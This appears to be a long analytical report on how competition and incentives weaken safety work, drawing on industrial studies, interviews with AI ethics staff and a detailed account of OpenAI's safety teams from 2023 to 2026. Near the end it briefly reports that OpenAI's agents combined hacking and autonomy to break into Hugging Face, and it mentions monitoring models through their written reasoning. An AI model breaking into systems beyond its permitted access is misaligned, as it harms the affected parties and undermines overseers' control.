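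Cohn and Wardlaw found that high injury rates did not predict more debt in later years, as we would expect them to if injuries caused debt through lost production and legal bills. Factories full of heavy machinery might also have both more injuries and more debt, because machinery is good security for a loan. To address such explanations, they studied a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price, all of which changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. They estimated from these events that injury rates fall by 8.4 to 11.9 percent when cash flow rises by one standard deviation. An alternative explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three events, which affected different companies.

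The evidence is mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw found no relation between ordinary changes in cash flow and injuries once they compared each workplace with itself over time. They also cite a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study was small, and because it counted violations found by inspectors, it may have missed cuts that made work more dangerous without breaking a rule. However, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose when companies broke their loan terms and their creditors gained more control.

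Most of these injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts. BP's managers at Texas City also looked at injury rates, and missed the growing danger of an explosion. Cohn and Wardlaw's results are strong evidence that companies short of money neglect everyday safety, but a company could do that without raising its risk of a disaster, or raise that risk while still preventing everyday injuries.

### Pressure near a target

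Pressure may also come from a target that is just within reach. A later study by Madsen, of Brigham Young University, covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit goal. For every 10 percent that results differed from the goal in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely.

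This makes some sense if an airline close to its goal can reach it by spending a little less on safety. An airline far above the goal does not need the savings, and one far below would miss the goal anyway. Madsen doubted that managers make this trade-off consciously, so the finding could reflect gradual drift as well as deliberate choice.

Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel also found that workplace injury rates were 12 percent higher at companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. They suspected that heavier workloads and cuts in maintenance and training were the cause.

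Rose's results suggest that the least profitable airlines are the most dangerous, whereas Madsen found that airlines were relatively safe when they did much worse than usual. Both can be right, because Rose looked at the level of profit and Madsen compared profit with what the airline had come to expect. A company can be under pressure without being poor, and a rich company that can only just meet its launch date may be in more danger than a poor one.

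### Why nuclear plants may have become safer

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, while the new owners charged market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety to make money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

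Output and safety can rise together because many of the faults that make a reactor dangerous also shut it down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a 30-day shutdown costs its owner about $29 million in sales. A repair that reduces the chance of such a shutdown from 15 to 5 percent is worth about $2.9 million to the owner, before counting any benefit to people living nearby. A utility that can recover its costs through regulated prices has less to lose from one. Supporters of the sales therefore expected the new owners to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns, as Hausman (2011) put it in an earlier version of the paper.

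The same incentive gives owners no reason to make repairs that would only limit the harm from a rare leak, and it can even encourage them to postpone work that requires switching the reactor off. Hausman's result suggests that the helpful effect was stronger in this industry, but there are several reasons to doubt it. Dangerous events at reactors are rare, and Hausman (2014) acknowledged in a summary for a London School of Economics blog that the estimates were noisy. Companies also chose which reactors to buy, and may have picked badly run ones that were likely to improve anyway. Some of the new owners ran many reactors, so they may have improved safety through experience rather than because they wanted to sell more power.

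Most importantly, the sales changed the reactors' ownership and pricing but left federal safety regulation in place, so the study is about competition between companies with compulsory safety duties. Outside scrutiny may have helped keep the reactors safe. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences. Something else about those reactors could still explain both the longer reviews and the fewer reported events.

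### Experiments on near misses

Experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation because researchers decide who receives which information. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people learn from near misses. In their first experiment, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and worse after a failure.

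In another experiment, people had to decide themselves whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover through bad weather or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often the equipment failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

Some of this reaction could be sensible. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of failure in a storm is either 10 or 40 percent, with both equally likely. After one safe trip, the driver should think the lower figure is 60 percent likely to be right, which reduces the estimated chance of failure on the next trip from 25 to 22 percent. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking managers to write down a probability before a launch may therefore not be enough, since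 they can write down the same number as before and worry less about it.

Near misses can make people more cautious as well as bolder. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. If this holds inside companies, it matters a great deal who writes the incident report, because the same event could be described as "the backup system contained the leak" or "the leak stopped an hour before the backup would have failed".

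*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that people judge a decision as less ethical when bad luck gives it a bad result. This is only a mild reason to doubt Dillon and Tinsley's results, which also concern how outcomes affect people's judgement of decisions, because their experiment was different and tested a different kind of judgement.

A bigger difficulty is that a laboratory task takes a few minutes and nobody's career depends on it. Participants also decide alone, whereas a launch decision usually follows weeks of meetings in which colleagues can correct or reinforce one another's mistakes. The NASA staff's ratings in the first experiment show that experience with dangerous projects does not remove the tendency, but nobody knows how often the tendency changes a real launch decision.

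### Does failure stop production at an AI company?

The contrast between the nuclear study and the others suggests that the effect of competition on safety at AI companies may depend on which failures would interrupt their business. A model that keeps crashing loses customers, much as a faulty reactor loses sales. But dangers that customers have little reason to care about, such as help with biological weapons, do not interrupt sales. Hausman's findings give no reason to expect competition to reduce those dangers, unless a regulator or a court can take the model off the market.

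Rose's findings on large airlines are not very reassuring either, because those airlines worked under a safety regulator with inspectors. Frontier AI companies can raise huge sums, so they may not need to cut safety spending to survive, but money does not give them more time to test if a rival plans to launch next week.

Nearly all the large banks had a risk officer by the time of the crisis, so having one did little to distinguish safer banks from riskier ones. Outsiders could score AI companies much as Ellul and Yerramilli scored banks, by asking whether the head of safety is an executive officer, how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how often the board's safety committee meets. It would also help to record what the head of safety is rewarded for, given what Pernell and her colleagues argue about risk officers.

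It would be harder to find accident data to compare the scores with. None of these studies includes an AI company, and there is no count of AI accidents as consistent as the one for airlines. There are also very few frontier AI companies. Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines and still got a rather imprecise first estimate. Ten AI companies over three years would give 30 observations. Even if accidents were as common as in Rose's data, the margin of error would be about five times as wide, which is too wide to detect a 7 percent difference in accidents.

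## Interviews with people who do safety and ethics work in AI companies

There are too few AI companies to compare their accident rates, but researchers can ask the staff what happens when they raise a problem. Most of these interviews have been with people who work on fairness, transparency and privacy, which companies usually call AI ethics or responsible AI. Catastrophic risk is a different subject, but the people who work on it have a similar role, since both groups look for possible harm in products that other people are in a hurry to launch.

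### Three early studies

Technology companies began hiring more ethics staff after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US presidential election. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Nearly all named outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed. Many found it hard to say where in the company the job belonged, for example whether they should report to the head of technology or the chief lawyer. One executive said that a company following rules that did not yet exist would be "at a disadvantage". This is direct testimony that competition penalizes caution, although blaming rivals is also a convenient excuse.

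*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, in jobs ranging from engineering to law and sales. More than half worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The interviewees most often said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, mainly from disastrous news coverage. Some took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem.

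*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more. Product teams were usually friendly and agreed that the work mattered, but had no time for it. "No one was antagonistic to it," said one interviewee, who blamed the pressure to launch. Ali and colleagues call the ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade product teams they had no authority over.

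### How staff lose influence day to day

Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. A serious objection at that stage means a rushed fix or a delay, so it is unwelcome even when it is right. The same staff reported good experiences with teams that came to them while still designing the product. Product managers also controlled the schedule and much of the money. Ethics staff who needed a better dataset sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for it. NASA's safety staff similarly depended on the shuttle programme for funds.

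Companies also had no good way to give people credit for the work. At nearly every meeting of ethics staff that Metcalf and colleagues attended, someone brought up how hard it was to include a measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. One person told Rakova and colleagues that many volunteers on a responsible AI team had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict this.

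The lack of a measure also affected decisions about products. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had interned at a company whose revenue depended on how much people used its platform. His job was to find evidence that the platform caused real-life harm, strong enough to prove that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing the platform down. He never saw evidence that strong there, so the company kept pursuing growth. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted restraint, as it was on Thiokol's engineers the night before Challenger's launch.

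Without formal authority, staff depended on goodwill. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that managers listened to them because they were senior. A more junior data scientist, who volunteered with a responsible AI team, had seen ethical problems but could not get managers and the team to talk to each other. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked most closely with product teams that cared, and sometimes gave up on those that did not. The least careful teams may therefore have received the least scrutiny. Some product managers may not have known whom to ask. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology firms through personal connections, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

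Objecting could also harm a person's career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a product one day, with nothing to protect him. He also thought it unreasonable to expect junior staff to tell a team to cancel a launch. Many interviewees believed the risk was greater for women and people of colour, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

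*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much speaking out harms people in other industries. It covers cases from 1978 to 2020. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43 to 57 percent of them, and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. An engineer who objects in a meeting probably risks much less than someone who reports an employer's wrongdoing, but may not be sure of that beforehand.

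Frequent reorganisations made all this harder. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his team had already tried. He thought managers had come to treat the company's structure like a web page, which they kept adjusting in the hope of slightly better numbers. A new boss is a nuisance for most employees, but an ethics worker whose influence rests on personal relationships can lose much of it in a reshuffle, even if the team keeps its staff and budget and nobody meant to weaken it. The same reshuffle can be both an ordinary reorganisation and a form of marginalisation, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

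### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed confidentiality agreements or company lawyers had advised them not to talk. The missing interviews could bias the results in either direction, because people with the worst experiences may have the most to fear from talking, and contented employees may see no reason to take the risk.

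It is also hard to estimate how common a problem is from a small sample. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 42 percent of whom were volunteers. Even if they had chosen these people at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent. But they found some of them through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar views.

Researchers have rarely interviewed the managers who turned the advice down. One exception is a director at a large technology company, who told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said that ethical problems "rarely surface", that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. His confidence looks misplaced, because academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms.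 But he was right that a small team cannot check everything, and a company might reasonably give the work to product teams if it also gave them the training and time.

The interviews also cannot show how often the rejected advice was good. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor who had one recommendation out of a hundred rejected would count towards that figure, and that recommendation might have been a bad idea. To find out whether companies ignore good warnings, researchers would have to follow a set of recommendations over time and see which rejections led to harm.

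### What staff had when they changed products

Some ethics staff did get products changed. Making suggestions during design helped, because they could still alter a project's direction. Word choice also helped. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another interviewee found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results.

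Evidence that people could see for themselves also worked. An employee in the study by Rakova and colleagues sent important coworkers screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to win their support. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers investigated models due for release and found possible bias.

These successes still depended on unusually persistent people. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a more reliable process. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any product rated sensitive in the assessment. Most of these interviewees liked the process. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted to go further and give people at many levels, from employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule.

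None of these studies compared similar teams with and without such advantages, so they cannot show which advantages helped. Outsiders probably also hear about too few of the successes. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

### What has changed since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies, and finds progress. Before 2022, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who did often improvised. Since 2023, more of them have described regular tests, specialist jobs and written procedures, and at some companies good documentation now counts in employees' performance measures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought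 companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Many of the researchers asked similar people similar questions, and about 80 percent of the studies included participants from the United States, so these are not 120 independent confirmations. But the complaint also appears in the most recent studies, where interviewees in 2024 and 2025 said that deadlines left them time for only superficial checks for bias. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on 2023 interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight American technology companies, found that teams were still so new and small that contractors and volunteers did a significant part of the work.

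Together these findings suggest that companies can make safety work more professional without giving it more power. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and fills in forms without changing its decisions. They report that internal review boards for algorithms are still rare and often lack clear authority.

Their review also identifies two arguments that persuaded managers to invest. One was customer demand, which in two recent studies helped staff working to make AI decisions easier to explain. The other was regulation, including laws that had not yet taken effect. Staff could then present their work as a condition for selling the product instead of an optional extra. This supports the claim that safety work is weaker when it is optional, although the evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts of what persuaded their managers.

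### Do the findings apply to catastrophic risk?

Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older kinds of AI, such as systems that sort or score people. They are unsure whether the findings hold for companies that build large general models, and call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Drawing on safety science, Kroll and colleagues treat rushed work and bad incentives as dangers in any complex system, which gives some reason to expect that the findings do hold for these companies.

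Some evidence comes from newer kinds of work, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a generative AI system to find its flaws. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teamers, found that how effective their testing was depended on resources, how the company divided up the tasks, and competing priorities.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deals more directly with catastrophic risk, because its interviewees discussed AI that takes over AI research and might then improve itself very quickly. All the participants from frontier companies had thought about this and said that their colleagues regularly discussed it. One was impressed that "leaders are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". In 2019, by contrast, many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that responsible AI could be a taboo subject at work. But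 the participants from frontier companies also described huge commercial incentives to develop more capable AI quickly, and leaders who sincerely discuss a danger may still give nobody the power to delay a launch because of it.

An earlier report commissioned by the US government was gloomier. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of the report, who said the level of concern among workers at leading AI companies was "difficult to overstate". This is one person's impression of what employees said and does not show how many of them were worried.

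Some of the older findings probably apply less to staff who work on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's rules require tests for dangerous abilities before a launch, so a product team cannot forget to consult the testers, though it can still leave them too little time. These staff also have skills that rival companies want, so objecting is less risky for them.

Someone who works on fairness can show colleagues a biased result, but nobody can show them a catastrophe that has not happened. Offering to help make a better product is also less persuasive when the danger, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons, does not affect the customer. Staff who work on such dangers may therefore need formal authority more than the ethics staff did, because one of the best informal methods is less likely to work for them.

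AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees at AI companies, has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey that could fill part of the gap. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to compare companies. Participation is voluntary, so people with a grievance may be more likely to answer.

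AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders raising concerns, and reports that anonymous disclosures through journalists have recently outpaced public ones. Anonymity lets people speak while still employed, but makes their accounts hard to check. Public resignation statements, which give a name and a date, come only from people who have decided to leave.

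## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's safety teams than about those of any other AI company because so many safety staff have left and explained why. The evidence varies in quality. OpenAI's announcements and signed statements by former employees document some events, while reporters learned of others from unnamed sources. Florida's attorney general has alleged more in a lawsuit, which presents only one side. OpenAI and its former staff contradict each other on several points.

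### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The team needed a lot of compute because it planned to build an AI that could do alignment research and then run that AI on a huge scale.

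OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. Six unnamed people who knew the team's work said that it got its chips through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike has said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", though the size of the shortage is undocumented.

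According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the figure, but the state's lawyers took it from the New Yorker, so the lawsuit is not independent confirmation.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on what the 20 percent was a share of. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company would count it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips for the next four years. The pledge could then have meant any of these:

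| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the chips, all the time | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A fifth of one year's use, spread evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The same total, mostly at the end | 1,000 to 2,000 | 14,000 to 17,000 |

A share of 1 to 2 percent would break the pledge on the first two readings, but on the third it would have been on schedule. That defence works only if OpenAI devotes at least 14,000 of those chips to the problem in the year to July 2027. It would have to do so without the team it created to use them.

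The New Yorker's figure has a similar problem, because it may be a share of the chips OpenAI had in spring 2024 rather than those it had secured by July 2023. If so, 1 to 2 percent of the later total would equal a fifth of the earlier one only if the total had grown ten- to twentyfold in ten months.

Sutskever and Leike also promised the computing power to the problem, not to their own team, and wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore count alignment research elsewhere in the company toward the promise, but it could not easily include its ordinary safety work on ChatGPT, which Sutskever and Leike had described as additional.

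OpenAI could have kept this pledge in full while safety's share of its computing power shrank, because the pledge covered only the computing power the company had already secured. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026.

This makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It is easier to show that the team was short of chips, because its leader and several other people said so. But AI companies seldom have enough chips for everyone, and nobody has published how often OpenAI refused requests from its other research teams. If it refused them just as often, the shortage would be evidence that OpenAI kept its promise poorly, but not that it marginalised the team.

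Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back within days. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. The first account suggests that the team's budget depended on one powerful supporter, while the second suggests that OpenAI never gave the pledge much priority. In both accounts, executives who also had products to launch controlled the safety team's main resource.

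### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was then a few months old. Three unnamed people told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal carried, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers finished in one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

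A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

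The fallback was a good idea, because testers can report bad news more easily when the company will still have something to launch. But it helps only when the failure is clear. An ambiguous result takes time to investigate, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI would therefore probably have treated an unclear result as a pass.

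The model was also tested outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, looked for flaws in the model from early March to late June. They started about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. They worked with versions from different stages of training, so they did not have the finished product for all ten weeks before the launch.

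Florida's lawyers go further than the Post's sources. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, that GPT-4o needed months of testing, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Emails proving that OpenAI moved the launch to beat Google and that Altman overruled safety staff would be some of the best evidence yet that competition weakens safety work. So far these are only allegations, and the Preparedness representative told the Post that the team had the full support of top executives. In claiming that GPT-4o needed months of testing, the lawyers also ignore the outside testers.

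The lawsuit links the rushed tests to harm that GPT-4o allegedly did to users, including a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. This link is weak because the tests under the Preparedness Framework were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, not for the effect of months of flattery on a vulnerable person. A few more weeks of the same tests would probably not have revealed that danger.

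The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and were dismayed mainly that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Departures from procedure can become normal in this situation, but OpenAI at first treated this one as something to avoid repeating. The Preparedness representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again," and the company's spokesperson denied cutting corners but promised more time in future.

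It is doubtful that OpenAI kept this promise. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, again citing unnamed people, that testers had only days to assess the company's newest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, replied that OpenAI had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly because it had automated more of its tests. Automation could justify a shorter schedule for tests that a computer can run and score, but it does less to shorten the time people need to understand a strange result.

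### Leike's resignation and the exit agreements

Sutskever's departure became public the day after the GPT-4o launch, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Florida Attorney General, quoting the New Yorker, says Leike had also emailed the board that OpenAI put products and revenue first, the power of its models second, and safety third. *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post from that month, notes that his complaints went beyond his own team and that he thought the company was neglecting the safety of its next generation of models.

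Sutskever gave no such explanation, and Fortune (2024) observed that his statement seemed to suggest he was not leaving over safety. Florida's lawyers claim that the rushed GPT-4o review led both Sutskever and Leike to leave. Neither man's public statement supports that, and Leike described problems that had lasted for months.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with more powerful models. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. So the staff moved away from the subject Superalignment was created to study, AI far smarter than people. Someone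 who moves from that to testing the next product is still doing safety work, but fewer people are left studying the original problem.

The team had already lost Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post from that summer, he said he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. He said that OpenAI then fired him for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, and that he had first removed anything sensitive from it. OpenAI denied that it fired him over the concerns he raised. Two and a half years later, the company had much the same argument with three other safety researchers.

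Former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements banned them from criticising the company or mentioning the ban. OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement, and anyone who refused to sign would lose the shares too. After Vox reported this in May 2024, Altman acknowledged the provision but wrote that he had not known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never used it and would change the paperwork. Vox then reported that company documents with Altman's signature gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. What he knew is disputed, because he may have signed the documents without reading every clause.

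The agreements make earlier evidence about OpenAI harder to interpret. Someone who left quietly before May 2024 might have been content or might have stayed silent to avoid losing a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left that spring and refused to sign, believing this would lose him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", and it is difficult to dismiss that as a pose when he expected to lose so much money for being free to say it.

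### What happened to the other teams

OpenAI reorganised its safety work at least four more times in the next two years or so.

| Date | Change | Where the work or people went | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and society were for AGI | Other teams | Documented |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission inside and outside it | Other teams, while its leader became "chief futurist" | Documented |
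| July 2026 | OpenAI put safety and research under one executive | Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | A staff memo, as reported by Wired |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divided up the work of the Preparedness team | Senior staff responsible for separate risks | Both sides agree on the arrangement but not on whether the team still exists |

The first two changes provide little evidence about technical safety work. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, but he did not think this view would be controversial among OpenAI's leaders. He also wanted to publish more freely than an employee could. Mission Alignment had only a handful of staff, and OpenAI described its end as a routine reorganisation.

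The changes of July 2026 affected far more people. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had announced the merger in a memo to staff. Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024, was leaving after the restructuring, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan noted that OpenAI had already placed its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years, so the merger did not end a long period of independence.

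By August, OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety. It denied having disbanded the Preparedness team, citing her oversight of the separate risk leaders. Constantin (2026) noted in an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

### Should safety staff work in a separate team?

OpenAI makes two arguments for these arrangements. One is that safety staff who work inside research can act earlier. A flaw in a finished model is hard to fix, but a safety researcher working with the model's designers can change the training method before anyone has much to lose from the change. The experience of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues independently supports this.

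The need to read a model's reasoning is a good example. Safety staff often detect bad behaviour by reading the steps a model writes down before it answers. Korbak and colleagues warned that some model designs could make this even harder. A company can't add readable reasoning to a model the week before launch, so someone has to object when researchers choose the design. A safety team outside research might not hear about that choice in time.

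OpenAI also argues that responsibility for the work moved but did not disappear. The company reassigned the Superalignment staff, and senior staff took over the Preparedness team's work. This fairly answers headlines that implied the work had stopped. It answers the worry about marginalisation less completely, because people can keep their jobs and titles while losing computing power, information, or influence with the chief executive.

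None of OpenAI's dissolved teams had the power to stop a launch, so the mergers didn't remove a veto. They may still have changed which disagreements leadership hears about. If the heads of research and safety are equals and cannot agree on whether to delay a model, they have to take the question to someone above them, who hears both sides. If one executive is responsible for both research and safety, that person can settle the question alone, and the chief executive and the board may never learn that anybody disagreed.

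Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, was in such a position when he waived a launch constraint he had imposed himself before the Challenger accident. Glaese's position is less bad in one respect, because she is responsible for research rather than sales. But researchers also face deadlines and competition.

A separate team also has a better chance of seeing the whole risk. Suppose a model is fairly good at both hacking and working alone for days. The person responsible for cyber risk might judge the hacking tolerable because the model needs supervision, while the person responsible for self-improvement might judge the independence tolerable because the model has no access to other computers. Someone who read both assessments would notice that the model's independence weakens the first judgment and its hacking ability weakens the second. OpenAI's agents used both abilities when they broke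 into Hugging Face in July 2026.

At OpenAI, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could be that reader. But the group's members are leaders with other duties, and because they review what others have written, they depend on someone having already asked the right question. It is unclear whether any one person still has the time, staff and data to look for dangers that fall between subjects.

Superalignment's history suggests that making a safety team separate does not protect it enough. The team had a famous leader who sat on the board, a public promise of resources and a mission that the company called critical, but it lasted ten months. After the Challenger disaster, NASA also created a separate safety office but left the money with the programmes. In both cases, other people controlled the resources the safety staff needed. An embedded team with its own budget could have more influence than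 a separate team that has to ask for chips every quarter.

Companies can combine these arrangements. An AI company could put most safety staff inside research, where they can influence designs, and leave the final judgement to a few people who answer to the board, much as the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme leaves it to a separate authority. OpenAI's proposal to let the head of safety veto training runs goes partly in this direction. But a head of safety who reports to the executive in charge of research would be vetoing her own boss's project. The veto would be more credible if only the board could remove her.

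### Three dismissals and a separate resignation

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI has never published its specific reasons. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement that ABC News carried, it said its work required "a high degree of trust".

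Each of the three gave a different account of what went wrong. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, so the two sides disagree even about what reason OpenAI gave him. A written explanation would have prevented at least this part of the dispute.

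Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. They wrote that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI should be able to check this against access logs and support requests, so it is the easiest of the three accounts for the company to verify.

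Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He accused OpenAI of putting its near-term interests first.

The three also denied a rumour that they had leaked information for The Information's 1 September article about the Astra model. They wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to persuade several companies to limit designs that people cannot monitor. They had heard another rumour, about a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

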